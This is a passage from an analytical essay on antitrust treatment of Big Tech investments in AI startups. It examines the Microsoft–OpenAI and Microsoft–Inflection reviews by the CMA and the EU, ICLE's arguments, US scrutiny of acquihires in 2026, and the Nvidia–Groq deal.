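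The minority-stake argument is weakest for Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, a deal that Manne and his co-authors avoided. The CMA began looking at it in December 2023, after OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and taken him back four days later. The CMA suspected that Microsoft had helped to bring him back and might now control the company. It concluded in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence since 2019.

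Microsoft had this influence without any right to appoint a director. The CMA examined Microsoft's investment, its supply of computing power and its licence to OpenAI's technology as possible sources of the influence. So a minority investor can have a great deal of influence over an AI developer without controlling it, as Microsoft did with OpenAI. The CMA could have reviewed the partnership if Microsoft had moved to a higher level of control. The CMA normally has only four months to refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation, so it was too late to challenge the influence Microsoft had acquired in 2019.

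Some critics suspected that politics had influenced the CMA's decision. According to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*, they pointed to government pressure on regulators to promote growth, and to the CMA announcing its decision a day after it launched the inquiry. The timing is weak evidence, because the launch was a formality. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) page shows that it had first asked for comments almost fifteen months earlier. The CMA explained its decision by saying that OpenAI had recently become less reliant on Microsoft for computing power.

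The European Commission came to a similar result more quickly. In January 2024, it began checking whether Microsoft's investment in OpenAI fell under the EU's merger rules. By May, Fortune (2024) reported, EU regulators saw no need for a formal investigation because the deal fell short of a takeover. This outcome is unsurprising because the EU test requires decisive influence, but it leaves open whether the investment harms competition. EU law has separate rules on restrictive agreements and abuse of dominance that don't depend on control.

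### Have the startups been locked in?

The FTC staff's prediction about switching costs is the easiest to test, because the contracts have changed so much since. The staff had some evidence that switching clouds is slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and a change to its published code suggests that it was still moving them 17 months later. Amazon and Google also offer their custom AI chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that leaves has to rewrite some of its software.

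OpenAI got out of its exclusive arrangement with Microsoft in stages. In January 2025, Microsoft loosened the terms to let OpenAI build more computing capacity elsewhere. This allowed for Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that started with $100 billion. But OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build its models into their own software, stayed exclusive to Microsoft until April 2026. The exclusivity over computing lasted five and a half years and the exclusivity over sales almost seven, which is a long time in this industry.

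ICLE would probably say that Microsoft loosened its terms with OpenAI because of commercial pressure. There is evidence for this, since the press reported in October 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had complained that Microsoft was too slow to supply servers. But Microsoft was also under investigation in several countries at the time, and the CMA gave the looser terms as a reason for closing its case. If the investigations contributed to the change, they did so without blocking any deal. That effect is easy to overlook when weighing the harm of blocking good deals against the harm of allowing bad ones.

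Anthropic was never tied to one cloud provider, but it has made large spending commitments. By November 2026 its commitment to Amazon was more than 25 times the $4 billion it had promised in 2023. Anthropic can add a third supplier, but it can't easily move existing work there while it still has to pay Amazon and Google for the capacity. OpenAI made its $250 billion commitment to Azure in the same year that their exclusive arrangement began to loosen.

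Commitments on this scale may put most of Anthropic's spending out of a rival cloud company's reach for years, even if Amazon and Google sought them only because they would not want to build such large data centres without a guaranteed customer.

### Should merger control cover partnerships?

In their undated ICLE white paper, Auer and Zúñiga oppose extending merger control to partnerships that don't bring control. They argue that this would make the law less certain and discourage deals that help startups grow, and that there is little evidence of harm so far. They acknowledge that companies often structure these partnerships to stay below the thresholds for merger review. Albrecht had argued that fear of the FTC makes investments more attractive to Big Tech than acquisitions.

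This weakens one of ICLE's other arguments. If companies choose minority stakes partly to avoid review, a stake's small size is weaker evidence of how much influence the investor wanted.

The worry about legal certainty is reasonable, and the Mistral case gives it some support. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* describes the CMA's test of dependence as so vague that it could cast suspicion on almost any large technology company's investment in an AI developer. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA was also open about using its merger powers to learn how AI markets worked. Reviews for that purpose may be useful to the CMA, but they are expensive for a startup with a few dozen employees.

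The best argument for going further is that a merger authority generally looks at one deal at a time, and many small deals that may each look harmless can add up. In 2024 the CMA warned of an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments among a handful of large firms, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*.

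Suppose a cloud company sells its own model in competition with five startups of equal size, and owns 14% of one of them. It cuts its price and takes $100 million of profit from the startups, $20 million from each, so it loses $2.8 million through its stake. If it owned 14% of all five, it would lose $14 million, which would make the price cut noticeably less attractive. The company would still be $86 million better off, so stakes of this size would weaken competition without coming close to ending it.

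Information may accumulate faster, because a company that runs a marketplace for AI models can see which ones its customers use, including models from developers in which it has no stake. According to FTC staff, Microsoft offered nearly 1,700 models on Azure by May 2024.

ICLE could answer that the web of investments has become less worrying as it has grown, because OpenAI, like Anthropic, now has rival backers it can play off against each other. That is a good reply to the fear that each startup will end up belonging to one large firm, but a weaker reply to the fear that the large firms will compete less hard with one another once they own parts of the same startups. Wider merger control wouldn't necessarily help with that second problem either, if authorities kept reviewing deals one by one. Repeating the FTC's study every few years might do more, and wouldn't delay any startup's funding.

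## Was Microsoft's hiring from Inflection a merger in disguise?

Inflection AI made Pi, a chatbot designed as a friendly companion rather than an office tool. On 19 March 2024, when Inflection was two years old, Microsoft announced that it had hired two of the startup's three founders. Mustafa Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Karén Simonyan its chief scientist. Almost all of Inflection's other staff moved too, according to the British decision on the deal, the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). The third founder, Reid Hoffman, was already a director of Microsoft.

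Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a license-and-hire deal, in which a large firm hires a startup's staff and licenses its technology but leaves the startup as a separate company. Critics often call this a reverse acquihire. In an ordinary acquihire, ProMarket explains, the buyer absorbs the whole firm to get its staff.

### What Microsoft got and what it left

Press reports put the payment at about $650 million, with $620 million for the licence and $30 million for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring. The CMA's published decision leaves out the sums but describes both contracts. The licence was non-exclusive and covered all of Inflection's intellectual property for developing models and chatbots. Microsoft also gained access to Inflection's computing clusters, increased an existing line of credit to Inflection, and agreed to lend back some of the staff it had hired so they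 could provide technical support.

Inflection kept its technology and its chatbot, Pi. It appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, on the day of the announcement and turned to selling AI models to businesses. In August 2024 it said it would let Pi's free users export their data and would limit how many messages they could send, to save computing power.

### ICLE's defence

The July 2024 submission analyses the deal in one paragraph. Manne and colleagues write that hiring the founders "currently does not fall under the scope of merger laws" and that the licence was non-exclusive. They admit that the licence might give Microsoft some limited control over Inflection's strategy, but they see no evidence that it would. Elsewhere they argue that an acquihire may make a large technology firm a stronger competitor to the market leader.

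Manne and ICLE mention earlier in the submission that Microsoft hired former Inflection employees, but their analysis of the deal considers only the two founders. This is a serious gap, because replacing nearly everyone who knows how to build a startup's product is much harder than replacing two executives.

They also group the deal with minority stakes. Microsoft had taken part in Inflection's earlier funding rounds, but this deal consisted of hiring and contracts, so their main argument about control doesn't apply. Critics were worried that Microsoft had absorbed most of Inflection, not that it now controlled the company.

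The argument about a stronger challenger also has problems. Manne and his co-authors say that such acquisitions pose only a minor risk because the two firms are not direct competitors, but Microsoft and Inflection both developed models and offered consumer chatbots. The market leader was OpenAI, Microsoft's partner. Microsoft might still have wanted the team in order to depend less on OpenAI, which would have been good for competition. That benefit had not appeared in consumer chatbots by December 2025, when Copilot was still far behind ChatGPT and used OpenAI's technology.

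### Why the CMA called it a merger

British merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common control, and it defines an enterprise as all or part of the activities of a business. Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets". It said that each employee had resigned and accepted a separate job offer, that no offer depended on how many others accepted, and that some people stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere. It also said that the licence only protected the new staff from being sued for using what they knew, and that Inflection still owned its products and could license its technology to anyone.

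The CMA relied on a UK Supreme Court test, which asks whether the buyer got more than it could have by hiring people and buying assets separately on the open market. It decided that Microsoft had, because the team came with established projects and shared ways of working, and could carry on with Inflection's plans for consumer AI straight away. The job offers were also less separate than they looked, because Microsoft made them only after Inflection had agreed to waive its claims. Inflection's new staff needed help from the people who had left, which suggests that the business had not stayed behind.

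The CMA concluded that the core team and its know-how were enough to count as an enterprise, and that the licence reinforced this. It reasoned that AI technology goes out of date quickly, so a company's intellectual property soon loses its value without people who can keep developing it. This reasoning also weakens ICLE's point about the licence, because Inflection's right to license its technology to others was worth less once the people who had built it were gone.

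The deal also had to be large enough for the CMA to review. Inflection's UK turnover was too low, so the CMA used the companies' combined share of visits to chatbot websites, which had to be at least 25%. In February 2024 that share was 60–70%, of which Inflection's Pi contributed no more than 5 percentage points. Most of it came from ChatGPT, which the CMA counted as Microsoft's because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. Copilot and Pi might not have reached 25% on their own, so the CMA may have been able to review the deal only because of Microsoft's minority stake in OpenAI.

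### Why the CMA still cleared it

On 4 September 2024 the CMA cleared the deal without an in-depth investigation. Pi had few users and had struggled to keep them. Its distinguishing feature was emotional intelligence, but competitors didn't see this as much of a threat and could have copied Pi's features if users had wanted them. Inflection's plans to sell to businesses were at an early stage. None of the potential customers who had looked at its models found anything that made them more attractive than established suppliers' models.

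The decision contradicts ICLE on the law, because hiring can fall under merger law, at least in the UK, and here it did. But it supports ICLE on the effects, because the deal did not remove an important competitor. The finding on effects matters more for ICLE's general view of these investments, although it depends on how weak Inflection was and is little evidence about a similar deal with a stronger startup.

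Ronan Scanlan, a lawyer at the firm Steptoe, warned that this broad reading of the law might require a vast number of companies to assess whether hiring staff counts as a merger, according to Steptoe's *Global Competition Review Quotes Ronan Scanlan on CMA's Decision* (2024). That is probably an exaggeration for ordinary recruitment, because few employers hire almost a whole company and pay its owners not to sue. The review also didn't delay this deal, because Microsoft had completed it before the CMA began.

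### How the EU review ended

Inflection's revenue was too small for the deal to meet the EU's merger thresholds. The European Commission therefore relied on a procedure that lets member states refer smaller deals to it, and seven states asked it to review this one. But on 3 September 2024, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of the cancer-test maker Grail, the EU's highest court held that the Commission can't accept referrals from states that lack the power to review a deal themselves. The seven states withdrew their requests, and the Commission announced on 18 September that it would not make a decision on the deal.

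The Commission had nevertheless concluded that the Inflection deal was a merger under EU law. Germany's competition authority came to the same view in November 2024, but it couldn't review the deal because Inflection had too little business in Germany. The EU case provides no evidence about whether the deal was harmful, because the Commission would have been unable to act even if it was.

### Was it a killer acquisition?

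Manne and his co-authors also argue that these deals don't look like killer acquisitions, in which a company buys a young rival to shut down its competing product. *Killing Innovation*, an article on the Yale Journal on Regulation's website, credits the idea to the economists Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma. They estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the drug industry acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions.

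Suppose a startup has to spend $20 million to finish a drug that would earn $60 million, $50 million of it from customers of an existing drug. An independent startup would finish the drug and gain $40 million. If the maker of the existing drug buys the startup, finishing the new drug adds only $10 million in revenue, because the other $50 million replaces sales the maker already has. The maker would lose $10 million by finishing it, so it drops the project.

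Manne and his co-authors cite Barnett (2024), *"Killer Acquisitions" Reexamined*, which disputes that killer acquisitions are a significant risk in digital markets. *Acquihires and Other Antitrust Ghost Stories*, a March 2026 post on ICLE's blog Truth on the Market, similarly argues that the evidence for killer acquisitions comes from pharmaceuticals and is limited elsewhere. This is a fair objection, but it also applies to ICLE's evidence. Manne and his co-authors argue that the prospect of being bought encourages investment in startups, but the passage they quote from Barnett is about the biopharmaceutical industry.

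ICLE is right that Inflection's work continued after the deal. Pi stayed online, and the team went on developing consumer AI at Microsoft. But this continuity also led the CMA to call the deal a merger, and ICLE's emphasis on it makes it harder to argue that no business changed hands.

*Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* (Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke, 2023) shows in a theoretical model that a company may also buy a startup to remove its main competitor for specialised staff, which lets it pay them less. This is unlikely to explain the Inflection deal, because the CMA found that AI developers were competing hard for skilled people and offering them large pay packages. It would be more plausible if only a few employers were left.

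### The American dispute in 2026

In January 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said the agency would look at whether companies were using acquihires to get around merger review. In February, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal called for an investigation into several license-and-hire deals, which they regarded as mergers in all but name. In March, the Justice Department's top antitrust official called such tactics a "red flag", as Godoy (2026) reported for Reuters. The FTC's top antitrust official went further that month, saying the deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting requirements, according to Koenig (2026) in *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*.

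ICLE's blog published two responses, the March post and another in April. ICLE's pages for them name no author, so the posts may not represent Manne's own views. The March post accepts that acquihires can be anticompetitive but disputes that they are inherently so, or that companies design them to escape scrutiny. It also argues that authorities can deal with them under existing merger rules.

The Inflection case gives ICLE some support on motive. Microsoft told the CMA that it didn't want to buy the whole company because it already had Copilot and had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. That is a plausible reason for the deal's structure, unrelated to merger review. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this explanation "to an extent", but that some indicated additional motives, which the published decision leaves out.

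Buying companies for their staff is also an old practice. Haekens (2026), in *Reverse Acquihires in AI*, quotes Mark Zuckerberg saying of Facebook, "We buy companies to get excellent people." But because Facebook bought the companies, authorities could review the acquisitions that were large enough.

*Acquihires and Antitrust*, the April post on Truth on the Market, argues that transfers of talent are too fleeting to violate Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. It also argues that the harm is too speculative for Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements that restrain trade. In ICLE's view, these deals help founders leave a struggling business and let employees change jobs.

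The argument about talent works better for a pure acquihire than for Microsoft's deal with Inflection, because Microsoft keeps the licence even if the employees resign. The March post distinguishes between acquihires and license-and-hire deals, yet its examples (Microsoft's deal with Inflection, Google's with Character.ai and Amazon's with Adept) are all license-and-hire deals.

The reported price further weakens ICLE's argument. About 95% of the $650 million was for the licence. If the licence was worth that much, Microsoft paid for much more than talent. If it wasn't, Microsoft was using the fee to compensate Inflection's owners for losing their team, which is close to what the critics say.

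Some lawyers share ICLE's doubts about Section 7. Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets* describes a panel where a speaker with FTC experience noted that these deals often transfer no shares or assets and usually include no exclusive licence. The speaker also thought it would be awkward for the FTC to challenge mass hiring while promoting workers' freedom to change jobs. But a senior FTC staff member said the deals clearly amount to acquiring assets, according to Koenig (2026) in *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*.

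Much therefore depends on whether a team counts as an asset. Fridman (2026), in the University of Chicago Law Review, sees a problem with focusing on the licence and analyses the deals as transfers of other intangible assets. US tax law provides some precedent for this approach, since it lists a "workforce in place" among the intangibles that a buyer can write off. According to an article published by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), a startup can remain legally independent while losing the people and technology that might have made it a serious competitor. Because Section 7 applies to an acquisition's possible future effects, the article considers whether it could cover such a loss.

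ICLE's argument about harm doesn't settle whether companies have to notify the authorities. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires them to report large acquisitions in advance, including harmless ones. Under its rules, an exclusive licence generally counts as an acquisition, but a non-exclusive one doesn't. The authorities must also disregard any device that companies use to avoid reporting and judge the substance of the deal. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) discusses this rule. The authorities still have to decide whether hiring a team counts as an acquisition. If the substance of a deal is only hiring and a non-exclusive licence, there may be nothing to report.

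FTC Chair Ferguson said there was no one-size-fits-all rule for when a talent deal becomes reportable, according to Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026). In June 2026, MLex reported that billion-dollar acquihires made him "a little nervous". But he also called the market for large language models very competitive and thought companies were more likely to buy technology to improve their products than to eliminate a rival. His view of these deals' effects is close to ICLE's, but he is much more suspicious of their form.

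His fellow commissioner Mark Meador was more worried about the effects. ICLE sees the prospect of selling to a large firm as an incentive to found startups. MLex reported in March 2026 that Meador replied that founders and investors who expect to sell to a dominant firm will choose inventions that suit it over ones that might displace it. Both effects are probably real, but neither side has measured which is larger.

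### Nvidia and Groq

The first serious American test may be the chipmaker Nvidia's much larger deal with Groq, a startup that designs chips for running AI models. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology and hired its chief executive and chief operating officer. The reported price was $17 billion or $20 billion, well over twice Groq's last valuation of about $7 billion, for a non-exclusive licence and some of its staff. Nvidia was also by far the largest supplier of AI chips, whereas Copilot was a minor chatbot, so the CMA's reasons for clearing the Inflection deal wouldn't easily apply.

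The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its licensing deal with Groq to avoid antitrust scrutiny, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). 许's *规避反垄断审查*, citing the New York Times, reports that the department had sent Nvidia a formal demand for information but had reached no conclusion by September 2026. The department could seek a fine but was not expected to try to undo the deal. Groq still operates independently and sells cloud computing.

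A fine for failing to report the deal would probably be small. The maximum in 2025 was $53,088 a day for each company, or about $19 million a year, which is roughly 0.1% of a $20 billion price. The investigation doesn't seem to have deterred Nvidia from such deals. In August 2026, Nvidia was planning to pay $6 billion to license models from the startup Poolside, invest another $1 billion and take on more than a hundred employees, according to a headline on the Chinese site that published 许's article.
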